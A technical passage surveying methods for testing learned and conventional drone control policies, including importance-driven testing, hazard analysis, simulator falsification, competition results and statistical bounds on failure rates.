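The program stops when the best and worst cases are nearly equal in every state, or when it has used up its test budget.

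Suppose a drone can fly around a building, which is always safe, or through an alley. In the alley, it stays safe with 99% probability if it keeps to the middle and 80% if it flies close to the wall.

| State | Best case | Worst case | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the building | 100% | 80% | 1 point |
| In the alley | 99% | 80% | 19 points |
| On the route around | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The program first queries the policy in the alley. If the policy keeps to the middle, both estimates for the alley become 99%, and the worst case in front of the building rises from 80% to 99%. This proves that the state in front of the building is safe, although the program has never queried the policy there, because the drone meets the requirement whichever route the policy chooses.

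If the policy flies close to the wall, the alley is unsafe. The choice of route then matters much more, so the rank of the state in front of the building rises from 1 point to 20, and the program queries that state next. The unsafe region grows backwards from a hazard in this way until it reaches states where the policy turns away in time.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes methods that check single steps from methods that check many steps. Here each query concerns a single step, but the result applies to whole flights because the model connects the steps.

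### A robot that avoids lava

In their first experiment, Pranger and colleagues used a simulated robot on a 7-by-7 grid. The robot could face four directions, which made 196 states. It had to reach a goal without entering lava. The tiles around the lava were slippery, and a step forward from one of them worked as intended only a third of the time. Two neural networks learned the task by reinforcement learning, one always starting from the same state and the other from random states.

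For the first policy, 33 queries were enough to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When the program chose its queries at random, it had to query almost every state to reach the same result. Ordinary test runs of ten steps from random states found only a few of the unsafe states and proved nothing about the others.

The second policy was safe in every state from which safety was possible, and the program proved this with only one round of queries. The first policy was probably unsafe in some states because it was trained from a single starting state. Training on one fixed layout of panels similarly weakened one of Zanatta and colleagues' drone policies.

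### A drone among buildings

The second experiment used drone policies from *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023), which were computed from a finite model rather than trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers divided the possible positions and velocities of a simplified drone into 25,515 regions and used simulated gusts to estimate the probability of moving from one region to another. Software then calculated the best action for each region, so the resulting policy is essentially a large table, with no neural network.

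The version Pranger and colleagues tested has 25,517 states. The drone must avoid the buildings and stay inside the permitted area with at least 95% probability. They tested one policy for each of five levels of wind noise, with 500 queries per round. An unsafe state counts as avoidable if a different policy could have met the requirement from that state.

| Wind noise | Avoidable unsafe states | Time with ranking | Time with random queries |
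|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 269 s | 1,793 s |
| 0.25 | 0 | 320 s | 2,227 s |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,264 s | 2,570 s |
| 0.75 | 15 | 1,383 s | 2,844 s |
| 1.0 | 775 | 2,422 s | 4,016 s |

These times come from the paper's appendix; its main text gives the first pair for a noise level of 0.25. Ranking made the calculation almost seven times as fast in the lightest wind but less than twice as fast in the strongest. The queries took a fraction of a second, so ranking presumably saves time by reducing how often the program recalculates its estimates.

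The 775 avoidable states are 3% of the total, which may seem surprising for policies designed to be safe. This is possibly because Badings and colleagues maximized the probability of reaching the goal without a collision, whereas the test measured only safety. A policy that takes a risk to reach the goal can do well on their objective but fail the test.

With a budget of 50,000 queries, random test runs found 613 failures at noise level 0.75, although only 15 unsafe states were avoidable at that level. Most of those failures must have involved unlucky gusts or starting states from which no policy could meet the requirement. A developer can't tell from the test runs alone which failures a better policy could prevent.

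### The need for a finite model

A finite model, like the grids used in some proofs, grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The simplified drone has six, half as many as a full quadrotor model. Badings and colleagues still ran out of memory on a six-variable satellite docking task with 158,125 regions, because the model had 560 million transitions. They solved it only by merging states with similar probabilities of success.

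Replacing the table of Badings and colleagues with a neural network would also weaken the proof. The table assigns one action to each region, so a single query checks the whole region. A network can give different commands at two points in the same region, so a query at one point does not rule out a dangerous command at the other. To keep the guarantee, engineers would have to bound the network's commands over the whole region, for example with CROWN.

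Pranger and colleagues reduce the number of tests by *clustering*, or grouping similar states and testing only some from each group. They tried this on a skiing video game with about 2.2 million states. The program grouped the highly ranked states and ran the policy from 20% of the states in each cluster. It marked the whole cluster as unsafe if any run failed, and as safe otherwise. With an average of 25 states per cluster, this required as few as one-fifth as many tests. The total time fell less, from 127 to about 86 minutes.

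With clustering, the result is no longer a proof. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe, five random tests will miss it 80% of the time. The program then treats the whole cluster as safe when it calculates the estimates for earlier states, so the error can spread to those estimates. The method assumes that a policy behaves alike in similar states, which testers can't take for granted with a neural network.

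### Starting from possible accidents

Hazard analysis does not need a finite model. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazardous conditions that could lead to those losses, and then the control actions that could create those conditions. In conventional software they can examine each controller separately, but a single network that does the whole job has no separate controllers to examine.

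*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the mission instead of the network. Its example is a simulated delivery drone trained with PPO to fly through a forest and land. It splits the drone's task into three subtasks: takeoff and flight to a point, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. One hazard is coming within 0.25 m of an obstacle.

For obstacle avoidance, they list four unsafe actions. The policy may fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there is none, react too late, or react too weakly. They then propose varying conditions that could cause these actions, including wind of up to 18 m/s, sensor readings delayed by up to five frames, a sensor view that is up to half blocked, slow motors, and fog.

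The published results cover wind and the number of trees in the obstacle avoidance task. At each wind level, the drone made 20 flights past a single tree.

| Wind | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In still air with a cluster of three trees, the success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 m/s.

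This conclusion goes further than the results. One of the 20 flights at 4.5 m/s failed, and even in still air with one tree the drone came closer than the required 0.25 m, although it did not crash. "Success" in the table therefore does not mean that the drone met its separation requirement. (An earlier presentation of the work lists the separation as maintained in still air.)

That presentation, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), places the hazard analysis in a seven-step development process. Developers set the requirements, build the simulator, define the rewards and safety requirements, train the policies, evaluate them, compare and approve them, and integrate one into the aircraft. Problems found in use become new requirements. In the drone example, adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. However,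 the wind test is now weaker evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar conditions, because the policy has been trained in wind.

### How the choice of tests can change the verdict

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) compared random and hazard-led tests of the same policy, which steers a simulated wheeled vehicle to a goal past one obstacle and several unsafe zones. In the paper's proposed process, a separate team plans the final tests, and the developers don't see the plan while training the policy. Here, the plan included 500 random starts and 250 starts close to the obstacle.

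| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed on all three measures with random starts but failed on two with starts near the obstacle. The difference in reaching the goal is small enough to be due to chance. The difference in time spent in unsafe zones is much larger. The requirement limits that time on every mission, which is stricter than limiting the average, because an average of 15.51 steps can include many missions with more than 20.

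Neither column gives the vehicle's true performance. The right mix of starts depends on the vehicle's *operating distribution*, how often each kind of scenario occurs in its intended use. Random starts overstate performance if the vehicle often starts beside obstacles, while targeted tests exaggerate the problem if it almost never does. The targeted tests still show where the problem is.

### Assuming that the policy could do anything

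Hazard analysis can also test the rest of the aircraft without predicting what the policy will do. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an analysis done before test flights of the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed military aircraft. Neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning first flew the aircraft in July 2023. The analysts assumed that the networks "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the safeguards would be enough.

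They found several gaps. The software limited the size of each command, but it did not block dangerous combinations of commands or oscillations that grow over time. Another safeguard switched the networks off when the aircraft exceeded set speed or altitude limits. Engineers could not easily change those limits, so they could not test the safeguard without flying the aircraft to the actual limits. The remote pilot also had no direct indication of whether a network was in control.

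The analysis took three sessions of two to five days, and some of its recommendations came too late to change the design. But its findings do not depend on a particular network's weights, so they still apply after retraining.

### Tests that stay useful after retraining

Most tests of a policy's own behaviour lose some of their value when developers retrain it. A search for failures often finds weaknesses peculiar to one network, and the next version may pass the same tests while failing others. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore select tests that many policies fail. They run each candidate test with $m$ different policies and calculate its difficulty:

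$$\text{difficulty} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{number of policies that fail}}{m} & \text{if at least one policy passes} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if all policies fail} \end{cases}$$

With 15 policies, a test that 12 fail scores 0.8, but a test that all 15 fail scores zero because it may be impossible. For example, the drone might start one centimetre from a wall at full speed. To keep the tests varied, the program sorts them into a grid by how differently the policies behave and how confident the policies are in their actions. It keeps only the hardest test in each cell.

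Betten and colleagues tried this on four simple video games, not on drones. They used 15 policies to select from the tests that two search programs had found, then ran the selected tests on 20 other policies. One of the programs had searched for failures of a single policy. In the game Breakout, the 20 other policies failed the solvable tests it found only 24% of the time. Selecting with 15 policies raised this failure rate to about 41%. In the other three games, the gains were roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. Each additional policy adds the same amount of computing time but improves the selection by less than the one before.

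All of these policies came from the same training program, so the results don't show whether the tests would still be difficult if the algorithm or reward changed. Each test also counts as a failure only if the game ends within ten steps. A drone's mistake may take longer than that to cause a crash, and longer test flights would make selecting tests slower.

### What each method leaves untested

Suppose a thin cable hangs between two trees on a delivery route. Importance-driven testing covers the cable only if the model includes it, and a hazard analysis covers it only if someone on the team thinks of it. Multi-policy selection may discard the test. If all the policies use a camera that can't detect the cable, they all fail, and the program gives the test a score of zero even though a drone with a better sensor could pass it.

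The methods also differ in how they handle combinations of conditions. A finite model includes every combination of its variables but can have only a few of them. A hazard analysis can list many more conditions, but testers may try them one at a time. For example, Senczyszyn and colleagues report flights past one tree in wind and past three trees in still air, but none past three trees in wind.

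## Searching simulators for situations that make a drone crash

A program can search for dangerous combinations of wind, obstacles and sensor faults, whereas a hazard analysis relies on people to think of them. The program simulates a flight, measures how close the drone came to breaking its safety requirement, and changes the scenario to bring the next flight closer. This method, called *falsification*, has found many unsafe flights in simulators, but researchers have mostly tried it on drones with conventional autopilots rather than learned policies.

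### Scoring how close a flight came to failing

Falsification treats testing as an optimization problem:

1. Encode the scenario as a list of numbers. A box-shaped obstacle, for example, needs five: its length, its width, two coordinates for its centre, and its rotation.
2. Simulate the flight.
3. Compute a score that is positive if the flight met the requirement and negative if it broke it.
4. Change the numbers to lower the score, and return to step 2 until the score is negative or the simulation budget runs out.

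For a clearance requirement, the score can be the safety margin $m(\sigma)$, which is the smallest clearance minus the required 1.5 m. In *StellaUAV*, Schmidt and Pretschner (2022) used a score of this form to test a simulated drone that receives its missions through MAVSDK, an interface to conventional autopilots. The drone avoided stationary obstacles fairly well, but the searches found several flights in which it came too close to moving ones.

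Requirements with several parts or with deadlines need a more general score. Engineers write them in *signal temporal logic*, and the score is the flight's *robustness*. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the standard definition, which builds the score from minimums and maximums:

- For "$x$ is at least $c$", the robustness is $x - c$.
- For "$A$ and $B$", it is the smaller of the two values. For "$A$ or $B$", it is the larger.
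- For "always $A$ between times $a$ and $b$", written $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}A$, it is the smallest value of $A$ in that period.
- For "$A$ at some time between $a$ and $b$", written $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}A$, it is the largest value in that period.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 1.5 m from every obstacle for five seconds and come within 1 m of its goal in that time. With $c$ for the clearance and $d$ for the distance to the goal, the requirement is

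$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}(c \ge 1.5)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}(d \le 1)$$

The table gives one simulated flight, in metres.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance $c$ | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| $c - 1.5$ | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Distance to goal $d$ | 10.0 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| $1 - d$ | −9.0 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −3.1 | −1.3 | 0.4 |

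The "always" part has a robustness of 0.2, the smallest value in its row, and the "at some time" part has 0.4, the largest in its row. The flight's robustness is the smaller of the two, 0.2, so it passed with 20 cm to spare. A flight that stayed 10 m from everything would also pass, but this flight's lower robustness makes its scenario the better place to continue the search. If the program moves the obstacle and the smallest clearance drops to 1.4 m, the robustness is −0.1 and the search has succeeded.

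Taking minimums can hide an approaching violation when the parts of a requirement use different units. Suppose the drone must also never tilt by more than 40 degrees, and it reached 35. That part has a margin of 5, so the overall score is still 0.2. A change that brings the tilt to 39 degrees also leaves the score at 0.2, even though the drone is now within 1 degree of the limit. Dividing each margin by a typical value reduces this problem. The score can also jump when a small shift of a pillar makes the drone pass it on the other side, which changes the whole flight. Most programs therefore use search methods that do not need the score's slope.

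### Choosing the next scenario

In *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023) presented a search program now known as Surrealist and tried it on PX4's conventional obstacle avoidance. The published algorithm is a greedy search that improves a single scenario by changing one number at a time, although Surrealist's developers have since described it as evolutionary. It tries a step in each direction and keeps the better result. It doubles the step size after repeated steps in the same direction and halves the step size when both directions make the score worse.

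Suppose the program is moving a box sideways, starting at position 0 with a margin of 1.76 m and a step of 4 m.

| Step (m) | Positions tried (m) | Margins (m) | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 and 4 | 2.96 and 0.56 | Moves the box to 4 |
| 4 | 0 and 8 | 1.76 and 0.44 | Moves the box to 8, doubles the step |
| 8 | 0 and 16 | 1.76 and 2.84 | Halves the step |
| 4 | 4 and 12 | 0.56 and 1.64 | Halves the step |
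| 2 | 6 and 10 | −0.04 and 1.04 | Stops, because the flight at 6 broke the requirement |

The program stores earlier results, so this takes only eight simulations. But a greedy search can get stuck where no single change lowers the score, even if two changes together would cause a crash.

Evolutionary search reduces that risk by keeping many scenarios at once. In each round, the program selects those with the lowest scores, combines parts of them and makes random changes. *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone-testing program of this type.

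Tree search builds a scenario in stages. In TUMB, another drone-testing program, each level of the tree adds an obstacle, and the branches at that level try different sizes and positions for it. The program runs most of its simulations on branches that have produced low scores, but it occasionally tries the others in case one leads to a dangerous layout.

### Rewarding likely failures

None of these methods considers how probable a scenario is. *Adaptive stress testing* does. A second learner disturbs the simulated system at every step, for example with gusts or sensor noise, and receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability as a reward. If the flight ends without a failure, it receives a large penalty. Over a flight of $T$ steps, its total reward is

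$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t) \;-\; \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system failed} \\ \alpha & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

where $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $\alpha$ the penalty. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the best strategy is to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. Suppose a drone crashes after one gust with a probability of 0.01, or after five gusts in a row with a probability of 0.2 each. The single gust scores −4.6 and the five gusts score −8.0, because $0.2^5$ is only 0.0003. The learner therefore prefers the single gust, although it is the more extreme one.

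*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and reported the results to the ACAS X development team. The learner searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. It chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators instead of setting each disturbance directly. A variant compared ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace. ACAS X is not a learned drone policy, but the method would work with one because it needs only a simulator and a probability for each disturbance. The results depend on those probabilities, so if the model makes strong gusts too rare, the search will underestimate the probability of the crashes they cause.

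A learner can also search without regard to probability. In *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues (2024) trained a learner to send flight commands to ArduCopter, a conventional autopilot, and rewarded the learner for each requirement the autopilot broke.

### The UAV Testing Competition

The largest comparison of search programs for drones is the UAV Testing Competition, held since 2024 at the SBFT workshop on search-based testing and since 2025 also at the software testing conference ICST. Entrants submit a program that generates tests. Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, describe the first edition. Each program received six missions with three to six waypoints and could run 200 simulations per mission. It could change nothing except the obstacles, under these rules:

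- There are at most four boxes, which stand on the ground, do not overlap and fit inside a given rectangle.
- Each box is taller than the drone's flight height, so the drone has to go around it.
- The drone must still have a way through. A long wall across the route does not count as a valid test.

Aerialist, an open-source test bench by some of the same researchers, builds each scene, starts the autopilot, flies the mission and extracts the flight log. The organisers re-flew up to 20 tests per program and mission, five times each, because simulated flights of the same scenario differ slightly. A flight earned 5 points if the drone came within 0.25 m of an obstacle, 2 points between 0.25 and 1 m, 1 point between 1 and 1.5 m, and none beyond that. With an average of $P$ points, $n$ boxes and a flight time of $T$ minutes, a test scored

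$$\frac{10\,P}{n^2\, T}$$

A two-minute flight that averages 2 points scores 2.5 with two boxes but 0.625 with four, so the formula favours scenes with fewer boxes. The organisers then reduced each program's total in proportion to the share of its flights that were nearly identical. WOGAN-UAV, which trains a neural network to generate failing scenarios, won with 53.69 points, followed by TUMB with 52.00. Surrealist, the organisers' baseline, scored 9.67.

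Later editions halved the simulation budget and gave diversity its own ranking. In 2026, closeness to obstacles counted for half of the result, and variety among obstacle layouts and variety among flight paths counted for a quarter each. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, recalculated the 2026 results for three missions and added their own program to the comparison. The path diversity numbers are the average difference between each test's flight path and the most similar other path.

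| Program | Tests confirmed below 1.5 m | Path diversity on the three missions | Overall rank value (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 4.1, 3.1, 3.1 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues | 58 of 60 | 2.7, 1.4, 2.4 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 23.3, 14.4, 39.6 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 1.0, 2.7, 4.3 | 9.75 |

The ranking depends on how each criterion is weighted. TLQD's tests made the drone fly in far more varied ways than the other entrants' tests did, but only about a third of them brought it too close to an obstacle. A developer who wants to find many separate faults might prefer TLQD to the winner.

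**All these programs tested PX4-Avoidance, a conventional planner, not a learned policy.** The call for entries, ICST's *UAV Testing Competition* (2026), describes it as "vision-based", but this means only that it uses a camera. Shrinah and Eder (2025) explain in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* that PX4-Avoidance turns stereo images into a cloud of points and plans around them with a hand-written algorithm called 3DVFH*.

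They also used their knowledge of that algorithm to defeat it. Its cost function assigns a lower cost to headings close to the direction of the goal. So they placed one box across the route at an angle, so that the drone would follow its side, and a second box at right angles to the first, forcing the drone into a tight S-shaped turn. To filter out unpromising layouts, they ran the same planner in a simplified simulator about ten times as fast as the full one. Their program won both competitions in 2025. A tester of a learned policy has no cost function to read, so this approach would not carry over directly.

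### Predicting the result instead of simulating it

One simulated flight in Aerialist can take several minutes. A *surrogate model* is a fast, approximate predictor of a test's outcome, which lets a program examine thousands of scenarios and simulate only the most promising. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder trained a small neural network as a surrogate to predict the drone's smallest clearance from the ten numbers that describe two boxes. They generated and simulated 2,716 random layouts for a single straight route, using 80% for training and the rest for validation.

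To test another mission, the program selects one straight segment of its route and rotates and shifts the scene so that this segment lies on the training route. It then searches in stages:

1. Over 100 rounds, it generates random layouts and keeps those with the smallest predicted clearance.
2. Over another 100 rounds, it swaps in new layouts that make the set more varied, provided the predicted clearance stays below 1.5 m.
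3. It simulates the layouts that remain.

Shrinah and colleagues call a test critical if the clearance is below 1.5 m. Across three competition missions, 375 of 900 simulated tests (42%) were critical. Of the 2,716 random layouts, which already followed rules designed to produce interesting scenes, 265 (about 10%) were critical.

The two rates come from different missions, so the ratio of four to one is only approximate. It also leaves out the simulations used for training. With those included, the 375 critical tests took 3,616 simulations, which is again a rate of about 10%. (The training runs produced critical tests of their own, but only for the training route.) The surrogate therefore saves simulations mainly when testers reuse it on many missions, so it matters how well it transfers to new ones.

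| Mission | Route segments through the obstacle area | Typical prediction error | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set (training route) | 1 | 0.50 m | not applicable |
| CS4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 49% |
| CS2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 34% |
| CS5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 42% |

The error is the root mean square difference between predicted and simulated clearance. On CS5 it is almost as large as the 1.5 m threshold. The paper's explanation is that the network learned from a drone that crosses the area once. On CS2 and CS5 the drone comes back through the area and may pass close to a box that was harmless the first time. Rotating the scene accounts for a change of direction, but not for the rest of the route or the drone's speed when it arrives.

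The surrogate's inputs suit tests that place boxes around a drone flown by a conventional planner. The method doesn't require that planner, but a surrogate trained on one learned policy's results could mislead the search after developers retrain the policy, because the new version may fail in different situations.

### Searches aimed at learned policies

The first searches for failures in learned policies used games and simple control tasks. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Martin Tappler and colleagues searched a Super Mario game for a successful route, then started the policy near the dangerous points along it. STARLA, which Amirhossein Zolfagharian and colleagues published in 2023, combines a genetic algorithm with a model that predicts which runs will fail. It found more faults than random testing on two small control problems.

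The policy's own reward becomes less useful as a score for guiding the search as the policy improves. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a pole balanced on a cart, where every successful run earns the same reward, so the search program cannot distinguish a near failure from an easy run. A robustness score avoids this problem because it measures the distance from failure. The paper's method instead tests the hardest starting conditions first, such as a high initial speed, and then spreads further tests evenly. On standard benchmarks, it needed less than half as many tests as random testing.

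Learned policies also give testers a record of every failure during training. INDAGO, an earlier program, used this record to train a surrogate model that predicts from the starting conditions whether a run will fail. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced this surrogate with a world model that predicts the run step by step, including the policy's actions, and estimates whether it ends in failure. They tested it on a car that has to park, a humanoid robot that has to stay upright, and a car that steers by camera.

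The table compares the number of failures found by the best DreamTest search with the number expected from 50 random tests at the final policy's measured failure rate.

| Task | Share of starting conditions that fail | Expected failures in 50 random tests | New failures in 50 searched tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 0.7 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 3.3 | 21.5 |
| Driving by camera | 12.8% | 6.4 | 12.2 |

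DreamTest's search helps most where failures are rare, which is also where random testing needs the most runs to find one. For the camera-driven car, it finds only twice as many failures as random testing. The strongest rival search found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 new failures on the three tasks. For the humanoid, the difference between that search and DreamTest may be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also found that training records go out of date. When they repeated the recorded runs with the finished policy, more than half of the parking and humanoid failures became passes because the policy had since improved. Other runs changed from pass to failure. Earlier evaluations had treated the old records as correct. They had also counted a search as successful when it only returned a failure it had started from.

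Searches for failures in learned drone policies are still uncommon. Examples include Panda's search for harmful errors in satellite positions and the tool GARL, which searches for failures in drones that land on a marker. Developers of navigation policies usually test on scenes they designed. *ScanDreamer* (2026) includes 50 variants of each of six kinds of scene absent from training, such as a U-shaped trap and a gap only 1.0 to 1.15 m wide. These scenes are harder than random pillars, but they contain only difficulties the designers thought of. According to *FLYINGTRUST* (2025), a benchmark for drone navigation, most algorithms are tested only in simplified or idealized conditions.

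These search methods could be applied to learned control policies with few changes, because they treat the drone as a black box. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues adapted Surrealist and Aerialist to a four-legged inspection robot in three months, with about 600 lines of new code (*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, 2025). One experimental navigation algorithm completed 40.3% of the tests that Surrealist generated for it, and a newer one completed 71.2% of the same tests. The comparison favours the newer algorithm because the search had looked for weaknesses in the older one, so the group also generated a separate set of tests for the newer algorithm.

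### Contrived failures and duplicates

A low-scoring scenario may be unrealistic. A search might put two walls exactly where they make the planner fail, or send an obstacle at the drone so fast that no aircraft could avoid it. Once it has found one failure, it can produce hundreds more by moving a box a centimetre at a time. A long list of failures may therefore result from a single fault, or from none that matters in practice.

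Rules can exclude scenarios in which no policy could avoid a crash. Schmidt and Pretschner limit the speed of moving obstacles and keep them away from the takeoff and landing areas. *SPHINX* (2026), which generates tests for self-driving cars, discards scenarios in which a collision is unavoidable. Another check is to fly the scenario with a controller that knows the drone's exact state. In *Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting* (2025), such a controller also failed on the most heavily altered race tracks because the drone could not physically fly them, so the camera policy's failures there are weak evidence of a flaw in the policy. A scenario is certainly possible if the reference controller succeeds, but another controller might still manage it if the reference controller fails.

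A scenario that follows these rules is possible but not necessarily likely. Surrealist addresses likelihood indirectly by starting from the log of a real flight. Making a building slightly wider or moving it a few metres left gives a more believable scenario than arranging walls at random. But the search may drift far from the original flight, and it will not find dangers unlike anything in the logs. Adaptive stress testing addresses likelihood more directly, if someone can supply realistic probabilities.

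Duplicates are easier to measure, but the count depends on the measure used. DreamTest counts a failure as new if any of the numbers describing the test differs from every recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places, so a tiny shift is enough. Xu and colleagues therefore also grouped the failures by how the vehicle moved, and DreamTest's failures covered the most groups at almost every level of detail. This second check is necessary because varied tests can produce similar flights. In the 2026 comparison, Shrinah and colleagues' program produced the most varied obstacle layouts on all three missions, but its flight paths ranked third or fourth out of four for variety. The boxes were small, and the drone may have flown around many of them in much the same way.

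The criticism therefore applies most strongly to counts of failures. Each failure still proves that the simulated drone can break its requirement in that scenario, and a developer can replay it to look for the cause. But the share of searched tests that fail does not directly measure how often the drone would fail in use, because the program chose those tests for being difficult. If that share fell from 42% to 20% after a software update, the drone could be safer, or the search could have become worse at finding its failures.

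### When a search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares falsification programs on simulated systems that include cars, a pacemaker and an F-16 fighter, but no drones. Each program normally has ten attempts to violate each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. One program, Part-X, divides the space of scenarios into regions and looks for failures in each. The table shows how often Part-X and random search found a violation.

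| Requirement | Random search | Part-X |
|---|---|---|
| A car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| An F-16's automatic system keeps it from hitting the ground | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Random search ran 15,000 simulated drives without finding a violation of the speed limit. CRLFal, a program that uses reinforcement learning, found one after 31 simulations on average, and a program that asks a language model for suggestions found one on the first simulation every time. For the F-16, Part-X found no failures and estimated, with 95% confidence, that the share of failing starting conditions was zero to the precision shown, but random search found a crash after 147 simulations on average. The organisers had no independent check for the F-16 results, so a difference in set-up may explain part of the contradiction, but a developer who ran only one of the programs would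 not have noticed the contradiction.

In Schmidt and Pretschner's drone tests, a widely used evolutionary algorithm found no violation in one type of scenario, but a combination of algorithms did. Even the same program can miss a failure that it usually finds. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) tested its method on four simulated vehicles, including a quadcopter, and chose requirements for which a standard search found violations in 55% to 90% of runs. The remaining runs found none, although violations existed. Repeating the search makes a miss less likely. If each run has a 55% chance of finding a violation, the probability that five independent runs all miss is less than 2%.

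It helps much less when the score gives no warning. Lin, Meng and Zheng found that some failures of learned policies form large blocks, while others are isolated points surrounded by successful runs. Suppose a camera policy crashes only when the sun is directly behind a gap between two pillars, a condition that covers one in 100,000 of the possible scenarios. If the drone keeps a comfortable distance in all neighbouring scenarios, the robustness score does not fall as the search gets closer. The search is then no better than random, and 1,500 simulations have a 1.5% chance of finding the crash:

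$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1500} \approx 0.015$$

Nor can a search reveal failures caused by conditions it does not vary, which in the competition include wind, wires and low sun.

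## What a set of test results says about the chance of failure

A drone's *failure rate* is the probability that a flight drawn from the operating distribution breaks the safety requirement. The share of a search program's tests that fail does not measure this rate. To estimate it, testers have to draw scenarios at random from the operating distribution, or at least know how much more often each kind of scenario occurs in the tests than in use. With such a sample, even a test series without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

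### How much passed flights prove

If a drone fails with probability $p$ on each flight, it passes $n$ independent flights in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose it has just done so. A high failure rate would have made this result unlikely, and the usual convention is to rule out every $p$ that gives it a probability below 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

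The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this a bound at 95% confidence, because a tester who follows the rule in many test series will set the bound too low in at most 5% of them.

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, solve the equation for the number of flights, with $\varepsilon$ for the failure rate to rule out and $\beta$ for the accepted chance of error:

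$$n \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

| Flights without a failure | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

Even if Dutta and colleagues' 24 successful outdoor flights had been a random sample of the drone's intended use, the failure rate could still be almost 12% at 95% confidence. Accepting less confidence doesn't solve the problem, because 300 flights without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 flights with only 3% confidence.

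Failures in the sample raise the bound. If $k$ of $n$ flights fail, the *Clopper–Pearson* upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to learned policies that a vendor delivers without showing how they work. It counts a run as a failure if the policy breaks a safety limit or does not complete its task, so a policy can't appear safe by ending its runs early.

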